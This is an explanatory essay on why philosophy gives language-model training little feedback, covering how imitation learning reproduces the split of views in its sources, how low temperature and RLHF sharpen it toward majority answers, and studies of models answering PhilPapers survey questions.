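# Training AI systems in philosophy without verifiable answers

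## Why philosophy gives a learning system little feedback

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve a score, so what the model gets good at depends on what the score measures. In mathematics and programming, the score can measure correctness, because a machine can check a proof or run a piece of software. This is mostly impossible in philosophy, because nobody can write an answer key for questions such as whether people have free will, what makes an act wrong, or which beings are conscious. Researchers have still proposed several ways to train models on such questions, which differ mainly in what they use in place of an answer key.

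Developers currently rely on three training signals. The oldest is text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. Training a model to predict or copy what people have written is called imitation learning, and a model with no other training is called a base model. Imitation learning only requires that people have written a lot about a subject and that enough of the writing is good.

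Developers next use human ratings to turn the base model into a post-trained model, which acts as an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires raters who can tell which answer is better.

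The remaining signal comes from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a software test that scores an answer without relying on opinion. The model attempts a problem many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This requires a subject with either accepted correct answers or a mechanical test that can stand in for them. Recent progress has been fastest in subjects that meet this requirement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point to the rapid gains in coding and mathematics made by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

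### A proof and an essay

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper. The organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib endorsed it the next day. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that this is a much harder test than asking another model whether the argument looks convincing.

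Eight days before the announcement Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four things to check before believing a machine-written Lean proof. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the Lean community went through them:

- Is the theorem the right one? Alpöge had used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Lean experts and number theorists had vetted.
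- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical.
- Has anyone quietly changed a definition or added an axiom? Two separate tools compared the theorem with a clean restatement and found no substitution.
- Could Lean itself have a bug? Several independently written checkers went over the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One of them accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

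Suppose a model were given this theorem to prove during training. Lean would accept or reject each attempt, and the reward would be one or zero. Nearly every attempt at a problem this hard would earn zero. But a long proof breaks into many small lemmas that Lean can check separately, so the model would still get plenty of reliable feedback. Checking takes little compute, gives the same result whoever runs it, and doesn't require anyone to like or even understand the argument.

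*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a philosophical essay by De Toffoli and Duede about the same event, argues that a real proof has to be shareable and intelligible and has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have done none of this. A model trained to predict the essay's words would learn how philosophers of mathematics write and argue, and that some people hold this view. Alternatively, the model could write its own essays on the question, and raters could pick the best. Raters who think that proofs exist to guarantee theorems will probably be harder on De Toffoli and Duede's side than raters who think that proofs exist to explain them, and the reward model will learn some blend of the two. Neither procedure checks whether a proof has to give understanding.

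Lean is little help in deciding whether these 17 million lines are a proof. From the premises that a proof must give people understanding and that these lines give none, Lean can confirm it follows that they are not a proof. It can also confirm that the opposite conclusion follows from the premise that any derivation without gaps is a proof. Both arguments are valid, but the dispute is about their premises. Some parts of philosophy can be checked mechanically, but usually not the parts where philosophers disagree.

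The abilities of current systems show a looser version of the same divide. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), studied the most capable internal models at four large developers in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security holes, making code run faster, and rebuilding an existing program without seeing its source. The agents did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary.

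METR's finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that agents are better at some tasks because those tasks are easy to check. The tasks where agents excel also have other things in common, such as a clear specification. The causal explanation is probably right, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, because training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis of METR's transcripts, tested several explanations of where agents excel and found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributes mostly to the limits of the method and the dataset. Strategy is not the hardest kind of task to check, because a bad strategy eventually loses and someone can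 find out that it lost.

### What a philosophical question lacks

A subject has feedback poverty when a learner seldom or never finds out whether its answers were right. Philosophy is a severe case, for three distinct reasons.

Philosophy has no answer key and no agreed method for settling questions. The lack of an answer key would not be so serious on its own. The Riemann hypothesis had none for 167 years either, but mathematicians agreed throughout that a proof would settle it, so they could certify one within a day of seeing it. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, may also disagree about how far a strong intuition about one case should count against an attractive general principle, and then they end up arguing about the method instead of the answer.

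Philosophy also lacks later events that show who was right. Two weather forecasters who share neither an answer key nor a method can still learn from the next day's weather which of them was wrong, but no later event will show which of two philosophers is wrong about free will.

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the first two of these lacks to define a conceptual question, which is one with no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical issues fit this definition. Their examples of questions that are not conceptual include whether a given chemical causes cancer and whether the Riemann conjecture is true. The second example shows that a question can be extraordinarily hard and unanswered without being conceptual. The conjecture was still open when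 they wrote in September 2025, and events over the following fourteen months supported their classification.

Many subjects mix the two kinds. In the theory of voting, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is mutually inconsistent, but whether a formal definition captures what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual question. Buzzard's check on the statement of the theorem was also slightly conceptual, since Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend by it, though in that case the experts had long since agreed.

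The clause about making progress through arguments matters because without it there would be nothing to train. Philosophical skill is the ability to find, build and assess philosophical arguments well, which is distinct from holding any particular view. Someone who rejects De Toffoli and Duede's conclusion can still see that they should answer the reply that mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which no person could check by hand, but not the reply that philosophers are just jealous of machines. If people can make such judgments reliably, the judgments might provide a training signal even where there is no answer key.

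### Late evidence and no evidence

Feedback is scarce in other subjects too, and methods that work there might also help in philosophy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers this possibility in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He compares philosophy with forecasts about AI and with safety cases, which are arguments that a new system is safe enough to use. Both also lack evidence when it would be most useful. In 2025 nobody could easily grade *AI 2027*, a forecast of the coming years of AI development, and nobody can test an argument that some future model won't kill everyone without risking that it will.

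But these subjects have workarounds. Researchers can grade forecasters on short-range questions, or on old forecasts whose dates have passed. They can examine safety cases for systems where a mistake would do little harm. A developer could train on those grades and hope that the skill carries over to the cases that matter. Carlsmith sees no equivalent in philosophy, especially in ethics. Events don't settle small moral questions any more than they settle large ones. Researchers can observe how moral opinion changes and where a consensus forms, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right, so rewarding a model for predicting the next shift in moral opinion would teach it sociology rather than ethics.

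Carlsmith says only that this may make philosophy harder to get from AI systems than other research of this kind, and expects much the same methods to apply. The argument seems strong for ethics but is weaker where philosophy borders on mathematics or physics, because results in those fields sometimes refute a philosophical position.

Not everyone accepts that philosophy is so cut off from evidence. In reply to Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), an essay on the study of what philosophy is and how it works, one commenter argued that good philosophy needs feedback loops because people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter said that building a company, raising money and debating people in public had cleared up more of their own confusions than reading had. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would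 clarify and who had ever done it successfully. The commenter mentioned practical decision-making, their own values, and why people do the things they do. Those are real gains, but the last is an empirical question, as the commenter says, and success in business doesn't help decide between most philosophical positions, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can both run a profitable firm.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, for nearly the opposite reason: philosophy needs no physical experiments, so AI systems could get through it quickly. But this argument is only about speed, and the lack of experiments also means that philosophy has no experimental results to correct its mistakes. The essay's better argument is that humans presumably know all sorts of things about philosophy, and AI systems could plausibly mimic whatever lets them know it. Human philosophers did learn to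 do philosophy with equally little feedback, but it is unclear whether the material they have left behind is enough for AI systems to learn it too.

### Bad hands and bad arguments

Wei Dai took up that problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators of the time could produce attractive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Proposed explanations included that hands take up a tiny part of most pictures, that a single picture shows a hand only partly, and that developers hadn't collected enough good images of hands. Wei Dai thinks philosophy has the same trouble with data, because high-quality examples are scarce, much unhelpful writing is labeled "philosophy", and the subject makes up a small share of training data.

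The comparison is meant to predict that the hands would get fixed but the philosophy might not. Anyone can spot a bad hand at a glance, anatomists understand hands, and a developer who needs more pictures can take them. But nobody can produce good new philosophy quickly, nobody has a good explicit account of what makes it good, and it is hard to see whether a model is improving.

The hands did get much better, as Wei Dai later acknowledged. Progress in philosophy is harder to judge. Cooper and colleagues' index tests models on judging arguments, keeping their stated beliefs consistent and reasoning about decisions. Scores rose roughly in a straight line from late 2024 to August 2026, when the best model scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is about 91. This counts against any claim that models can't improve at these tasks without an answer key. It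 doesn't show that their philosophical conclusions are any truer, because the largest part of the index measures agreement with a few experts' ratings.

One comment under the essay distinguishes two things that "no training data" might mean. Good philosophy may exist and be recognisable, but take a lot of money and patience to find and sort. Or people may be unable to tell good philosophy from bad reliably, in which case no one could assemble the collection. Wei Dai gives some credence to each. Another comment suggests that the landscapes in the pictures may have been as wrong as the hands, and that people notice errors in landscapes less. Wei Dai doubts this about pictures, but the same could be true of philosophy, where most readers might miss a broken argument in a fluent essay.

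### Correct answers or endorsed reasoning

A developer might want two things from a philosophically trained model. The first is correct answers, so that if there is a fact about whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, the model finds it. The second is what Carlsmith calls "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith prefers this label to "good" or "correct" because some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively right answer. Even then, people might care a great deal that a model extends their moral concepts to the pigs as they would themselves. On this view, teaching a model philosophy is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith leaves open whose culture that should be, given that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection.

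The value of human opinion as a training signal depends on whether the developer wants correct answers or human-like philosophy. If the goal is correct answers, opinion is only evidence, and possibly poor evidence. Suppose a model produced a correct view about animals that nearly everyone rejected and would still reject after any amount of thought. This would be a success for a developer who wants correct answers but a failure for one who wants human-like philosophy, because the second developer's standard is people's considered judgment. Raters don't supply that judgment either, since they usually spend only a few minutes comparing two answers.

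## What a model learns by imitating philosophical writing

Imitation learning adjusts a base model slightly at every word of an enormous amount of text, including philosophy. Whether this teaches philosophical skill depends on the combined effect of these adjustments.

### Why the best prediction copies the split

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the training text, called the cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats.

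Imagine a library of essays on one question. They all open in the same way, and then each author names the view they hold. Sixty percent name view A, 30 percent view B and 10 percent view C. If $p_i$ is the share of authors who name view $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to that view, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

A model that gives the three views probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90 nats. Other choices do worse:

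| Probability on A | Probability on B | Probability on C | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.85 |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 4.15 |

No other set of probabilities gives a lower loss than the matching one. The extra loss from using $q$ instead of $p$ is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, taking $x = q_i/p_i$ shows that this sum is at least $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The extra loss is zero only when the two sets are the same.

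Now suppose that view C is true. The loss depends only on the shares and the model's probabilities, so C's truth doesn't affect it. A model that had worked out that C was true and gave it a probability of 98 percent would have more than four times the loss of a model that copied the split. On average, training lowers the score behind each view's probability in proportion to $q_i - p_i$. For C, this difference is 0.98 minus 0.10, so training would lower C's probability until it was back at 10 percent.

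Imitation teaches a model to reproduce the disagreement in the right proportions rather than to side with the majority. As the third row of the table shows, a model that puts 98 percent on A has twice the loss of one that matches the shares.

The relevant shares are those among texts with the same opening. Authors whose essays open by praising Kant will split differently, and a well-trained model will have learned that too. This is why people can get very different philosophy out of one base model by changing the opening. It also limits what they can get, because the model predicts what people have written after similar openings. Even if the opening announces an essay by the greatest philosopher of the next century, the prediction is based on writing by people from this century or earlier.

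### What philosophers think and what they publish

Real splits look a lot like the invented one. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey put up to 100 questions to professional philosophers, and 1,785 of them completed it, 23 percent of those invited. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each view on five of the questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2, other 11.4 |
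| God | Atheism 66.9, theism 18.9, other 14.0 |
| Are there moral facts? | Realism 62.1, anti-realism 26.1, other 11.8 |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism 48.0, vegetarianism 26.5, veganism 18.4, other 9.9 |
| Teletransporter | Death 40.1, survival 35.2, other 24.8 |

Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians, in this debate, think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. The teletransporter question is whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter.

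If philosophical writing were divided the same way as these answers, the lowest possible loss on the free will question would be about 1.1 nats. A model that assigned 97 percent probability to the answer that nobody has free will, and 1 percent to each of the others, would have a loss of about 4.1 nats.

A model learns from what people write, and the amount written about a philosophical position doesn't match the share of philosophers who hold it. A philosopher with three books on free will influences the model far more than a colleague who has held the same opinion for decades without publishing on it. Textbooks usually give each position its own chapter, however few people hold it. Journals favor new arguments, so philosophers who accept the standard view for the standard reasons have little to publish.

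The distortion can be large enough to reverse a majority. In the 2020 survey, 77.8 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, against 18.9 percent of philosophers as a whole. Specialists presumably write most of the technical literature on arguments for God's existence, so a model trained only on that literature might put most of its probability on theism. A model trained on everything philosophers publish would learn about the subject mostly from passing mentions by atheists, yet both models would predict their own training text very well.

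### How a copy can beat its sources

An imitator can still do better than the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out one way this can happen. The paper models the training data as the output of several experts and scores each output with a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that imitates this data perfectly, by minimising cross-entropy, learns the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

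Developers can change this split by setting the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the model favours its more probable outputs when it answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 60/30/10 split stays as it is. At 0.5 it becomes roughly 78/20/2, and at 0.25 view A gets 94 percent. Near zero the model gives A every time, so in effect it reports only the most common view among its sources.

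Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small models to predict the next character in the written records of games from the online server Lichess. One model saw only players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. Weak players mostly make reasonable moves and then blunder at a crucial point, and if different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions.

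The 1500 model didn't outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, which fits their theory that a vote only removes errors the voters don't share.

They also proved that a vote can produce the right answer even when few of the voters know it. Suppose one of ten authors knows which of four answers is right, and the other nine guess evenly among all four. The right answer gets 32.5 percent of the vote and each wrong one gets 22.5 percent, so a low-temperature model picks the right answer. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of random errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from "skill selection", where the model draws on the right expert for each question, and "skill generalization", where it goes beyond what any of the experts could do.

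A developer might hope for the same effect in philosophy. Most philosophers are specialists, and a model that combined each one's best work and left out their mistakes would be better informed than any one of them.

### Whether philosophers' errors cancel

The oldest result about such votes is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If voters choose independently between two answers and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. For example, the majority of 101 independent authors is right about 98 percent of the time if each author is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

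In chess, ratings and results show which of these situations a model is in, but the philosophical literature contains nothing comparable. A 60/40 split is what one would expect whether authors are each right 60 percent of the time or each wrong 60 percent of the time. No answer to the teletransporter question has the support of half of philosophers, so most of them don't hold the true answer, whichever it is. With more than two options, a vote can still pick the true answer if it is more popular than each of its rivals, but nobody can look up whether it is. If the 10 percent view in the library is the true one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the model's chance of giving it from 10 percent to about 2.

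Independence is even more doubtful. Philosophers read the same canon, learn from one another and write for journals whose referees did the same. Suppose the 101 authors belong to five schools of about equal size, and everyone in a school adopts the founder's opinion. If each founder is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of authors is right about 68 percent of the time, no more often than if only the five founders had voted.

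Empirical work suggests that philosophical judgments contain both individual and shared errors. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) cites studies in which the wording and order of questions, personality, alcohol and the decade of a person's birth all influenced philosophical judgments. Averaging over many authors should remove much of the effect of question order, since different authors meet the cases in different orders, but it doesn't remove an assumption that a whole generation shares.

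Low-temperature imitation probably helps more with arguments than with conclusions. When an author misreads Hume, equivocates on "possible" or overlooks a well-known counterexample, most others writing on the subject have usually avoided that mistake, so a model that follows the majority would avoid it too. But authors' shared assumptions affect whether they accept the conclusion of an argument that looks sound, and the model would copy those assumptions. It could write essays with fewer errors in argument than any of its sources and still be only as likely as the majority to be right about free will.

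### Following an argument in order to predict it

Verdicts make up a tiny part of any philosophical text, and most of the loss comes from the rest, which the calculation with the library largely ignores. If a sentence begins "This objection fails because", a model that can work out what is wrong with the objection will predict the next words better than one that has only learned which words tend to appear near each other. Training favors whatever lowers the loss, and on passages like this one, following the argument may lower it most.

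The chess models give this reply some support. They were trained only to predict the next character in records of chess moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. They still learned to play legal and fairly good chess, and when Zhang and colleagues plotted the models' internal states, positions clustered by which side was winning. To predict the text well, the models had to keep track of the game it described.

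How far this carries over to philosophy is harder to say, because an illegal move ends a game, but authors often make bad inferences and carry on. When an author is about to commit a fallacy, the best prediction is the fallacy, so a very good predictor would learn to produce both good and bad arguments, and to detect which kind of author it is imitating. It could even detect that an argument was broken and still continue it as the author would. A model can also learn shortcuts, such as that physicalists, who think that everything is physical, generally respond to a certain thought experiment in a certain way, without learning why the response might work.

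The reply therefore makes it plausible that base models acquire considerable philosophical skill. This would fit the steady gains on Cooper and colleagues' index, although the models it covers have also had a lot of other training. But the reply doesn't show that a base model would use that skill in its ordinary output, because the model is trained to write as well or as badly as the author it is imitating. Nor does the reply show that the model would reach correct conclusions. Even a model that could follow every argument in the free will debate would minimise its loss by ending 59 percent of its essays with compatibilism, if that is how often the training essays end that way.

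### How models answer philosophers' questions

If the cross-entropy argument is right, a base model's answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, should disagree with one another about as much as the views in its training text do. Low temperatures should narrow the answers toward the most common view. Most researchers have tested post-trained models, which complicates the comparison. They have either asked the models for their own opinions or asked them to answer as particular people.

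*What does AI believe in?*, an early test of models' philosophical opinions from December 2022, put the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers Survey, from 2009, to four OpenAI models and asked which position was more persuasive. The strongest model, text-davinci-003, gave philosophers' leading answer on 53 percent of the questions. The figure rises to 90 percent under a generous count that treats a question as a match whenever either the model or the philosophers had no clear answer. The author also warned that rewording a question could change the answer.

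Later models give firmer answers. *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey*, a forum post of January 2025, asked five models how they would answer if they had opinions. One of them chose the B-theory of time (on which no moment is specially "now"), switching the trolley, the correspondence theory of truth, a semantic account of vagueness, and the position that philosophical zombies are conceivable but impossible. Each was the most popular answer among philosophers in 2020, though the B-theory had only 38 percent support and the position on zombies under 37 percent. Five answers are too few to prove much, but a model that always chose the most popular answer would have given the same five.

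David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, put the 2020 questions to a range of frontier models. He found that the models often agree with each other on questions that divide philosophers. In Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he says they "compress the disagreement space". He had expected models such as Claude and Grok to differ more, given how their makers market them.

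The models in Freeborn's survey don't always side with the more common view among philosophers, however. They tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, while philosophers favoured eating meat by 48 percent to about 45. Freeborn also noticed that the models' answers resembled the beliefs of Bayesian rationalists and effective altruists. He suggests that training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) may be responsible. Part of the reason could be that philosophical writing differs from polled opinion, since people who think eating meat is fine seldom write papers saying so. Models from several companies share the tendency to favour vegetarianism or veganism, but nothing in their training tested whether that view is correct. Freeborn is cautious about calling these answers beliefs, because models play roles and change their answers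 under pressure in conversation.

### Simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, ran the most detailed test of whether models can reproduce the disagreement among philosophers. They collected 277 philosophers' answers to 100 PhilPapers questions, along with public profiles giving each philosopher's specialisms, interests, and place and year of doctorate. They then gave seven models each profile and had them answer as that philosopher would. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several small open models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and Haupt had trained further.

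On a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25, the variance of the answers to each question averaged 0.062 among the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the simulated ones. The variance among real philosophers was therefore 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. Measured by standard deviation, real philosophers typically differed from the average answer by about one step on the scale, and simulated ones by two-thirds to four-fifths of a step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every profile on ten of the questions.

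On the project page for the paper, Shi and Haupt give different figures, 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, or 1.8 to 3.6 times lower. The difference may come from how the answers were coded. Where a question had several options, the page describes choosing the most popular one, whereas the paper describes choosing the one with the highest variance. The models' figures are lower than people's under both methods, but the size of the gap depends on choices like this one.

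A bigger problem is that Shi and Haupt ran the models at a temperature of 0. Suppose a model's probabilities exactly match a 60/30/10 split among philosophers with a certain profile. At temperature 0, it would still give the 60 percent answer for every one of a hundred such philosophers, and the measured variance would be zero. The experiment therefore shows that models used in this way produce too little disagreement, but it can't show that they have failed to learn how much disagreement there is. Shi and Haupt list the effect of temperature as future work.

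Temperature is a less likely explanation for some of their other findings. Specialisms predicted views much more strongly in the models' answers than they do among real philosophers. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between a background characteristic and a position was 0.29. GPT-5.1 produced one of 0.93, between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding that a person is a biological organism. Temperature 0 exaggerates real tendencies, because once a view becomes the most likely one for a group, everyone in the group is assigned it. But the survey found no significant tendency of this kind among philosophers of biology, and only 19 percent of all philosophers hold the biological view, so a small real difference shouldn't have been enough to make it the most likely answer for that group. The models seem to have based their answers on the name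 of the field. Shi and Haupt had fewer than five such specialists in their own sample, so their evidence here rests mainly on the larger survey. The abstract of the April 2026 version of their paper, *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, describes the collapse as associated with these specialist effects, and no longer as driven by them.

The human data are also sparse. Philosophers had answered only 19 percent of the questions, mostly in areas they knew, or about 53 answers per question, while the models answered between 36 and 70 percent. With so few human answers, the correlations between questions are noisy, which limits how closely any model could have matched them. Even allowing for this, the models matched them very poorly. They tended to group questions by topic, such as God or the mind, whereas philosophers' disagreements cut across topics much more.

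Shi and Haupt also tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' actual answers. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and created each rejected answer by reversing the philosopher's. The correlations between questions became more realistic, but the simulated philosophers disagreed less after training. The variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions they all gave the same answer.

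Pizzochero and Dellaferrera got a more favourable result on a narrower subject. They started from an existing survey on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. In it, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had responded to 30 statements such as "Electrons exist". The researchers created a machine persona for each of the 535 people and gave it the same statements. On average, the personas' views were within a few percent of the humans', though they leaned slightly less toward realism. They were also significantly more coherent. A physicist may well agree both that electrons exist independently of any theory and that physics is only a tool for making predictions, but the personas combined such conflicting views less often. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera see promise here for survey research, which is fair if the aim is to estimate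 averages. But a model that is supposed to have learned how people think about a question should also reproduce their inconsistencies.

### Where the disagreement goes

Studies outside philosophy mostly find the same narrowing, though its size varies widely. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers to the World Values Survey with real answers from Singapore. The simulated answers varied less on all 27 items and kept only about 24 percent of the human variance overall. They kept about 70 percent on homosexuality, which seems to be the moral question the models treated as contested there. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 84 to 85 percent of the human variance. An ordinary statistical model kept only 72 percent, so the narrowing isn't unique to language models.

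To find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers have to compare a base model with the post-trained model made from it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these pairs on 59 survey questions about economics. In one task, the model repeatedly answers as an individual member of the public, and the researchers add up the answers. In the other, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option.

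The base models were better at answering as individuals. To match the public's answers, 25 to 27 percent of their answers would have had to move to a different option, against 37 to 46 percent for the post-trained models. Low temperature can't explain this gap, because the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which should make answers more varied. The base models' success was modest, though. Assuming all four options are equally popular would have given an error of 27 percent. The base models clearly improved on that assumption only on a measure that gives credit for near misses, where they did better in 20 of 21 comparisons.

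Base models also shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70 percent of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them, which resembles what Shi and Haupt's models did to philosophers of biology.

The post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentages. They still had the information about how opinion divides, but their own answers no longer reflected it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents the same gap in a simpler setting, where a model asked to sample from distributions it could describe gave the same answer in over 94 percent of calls. A current assistant could probably report that about 59 percent of philosophers are compatibilists and still endorse compatibilism nearly every time it was asked for its own view.

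These comparisons concern economic opinions and artificial distributions, and philosophy might be different. The closest thing to a philosophical test is *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), which used a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Eight post-trained models from six companies scored below the human average on all four scales and differed from each other less than people do. The paper also compared the base and post-trained versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The base version was within the human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". Post-training had therefore moved this model's average answer, which could matter more in philosophy than reducing the spread of answers, because it changes which view the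 model ends up with. A single pair can't show which part of post-training was responsible or whether other models would change in the same way.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the variation seen among humans disappears during post-training, and that low temperature removes more of it. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open which step of post-training is responsible. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* offers a partial answer. In tests that included the colours people associate with words, models trained on human or AI preferences were less varied than both their base versions and versions trained only to follow instructions.

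## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

RLHF could cause some of this narrowing, because it can train a model to almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a doctor may lie to spare a dying patient distress, and the model gives two answers. One is yes, on the consequentialist grounds that only results matter and this lie does more good than harm. The other is no, on the Kantian grounds that a lie manipulates the patient instead of respecting their ability to decide for themselves, so it is wrong whatever the results. Many people compare the answers, and 60 percent prefer the consequentialist one.

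The reward model gives every answer $y$ a number $r(y)$. Developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers either one. If the gap is 2, it predicts an 88 percent chance that the rater prefers the answer with the higher reward. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in imitation learning, so the best prediction is again the actual split among raters. A 60 percent prediction requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The split is still preserved at this stage because it can be calculated from the gap.

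The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of an answer before this training (the reference policy) and $\pi(y)$ the probability after it, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

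$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the example, training multiplies the odds of the consequentialist answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the model gives that answer after training, depending on how often it gave it before.

| $\beta$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

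If the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the raters' split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999 percent probability that the model gives the majority's answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

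Raising a split to the power of $1/\beta$ has the same effect as sampling from it at a temperature of $\beta$. A user can change the sampling temperature, but RLHF builds the sharpening into the model's parameters, and raising the temperature afterwards is a poor fix. When Slocum and colleagues tried a temperature of 1.4 on a model trained with direct preference optimization, which has the same optimum as RLHF, its short stories became more varied but contained many non-words.

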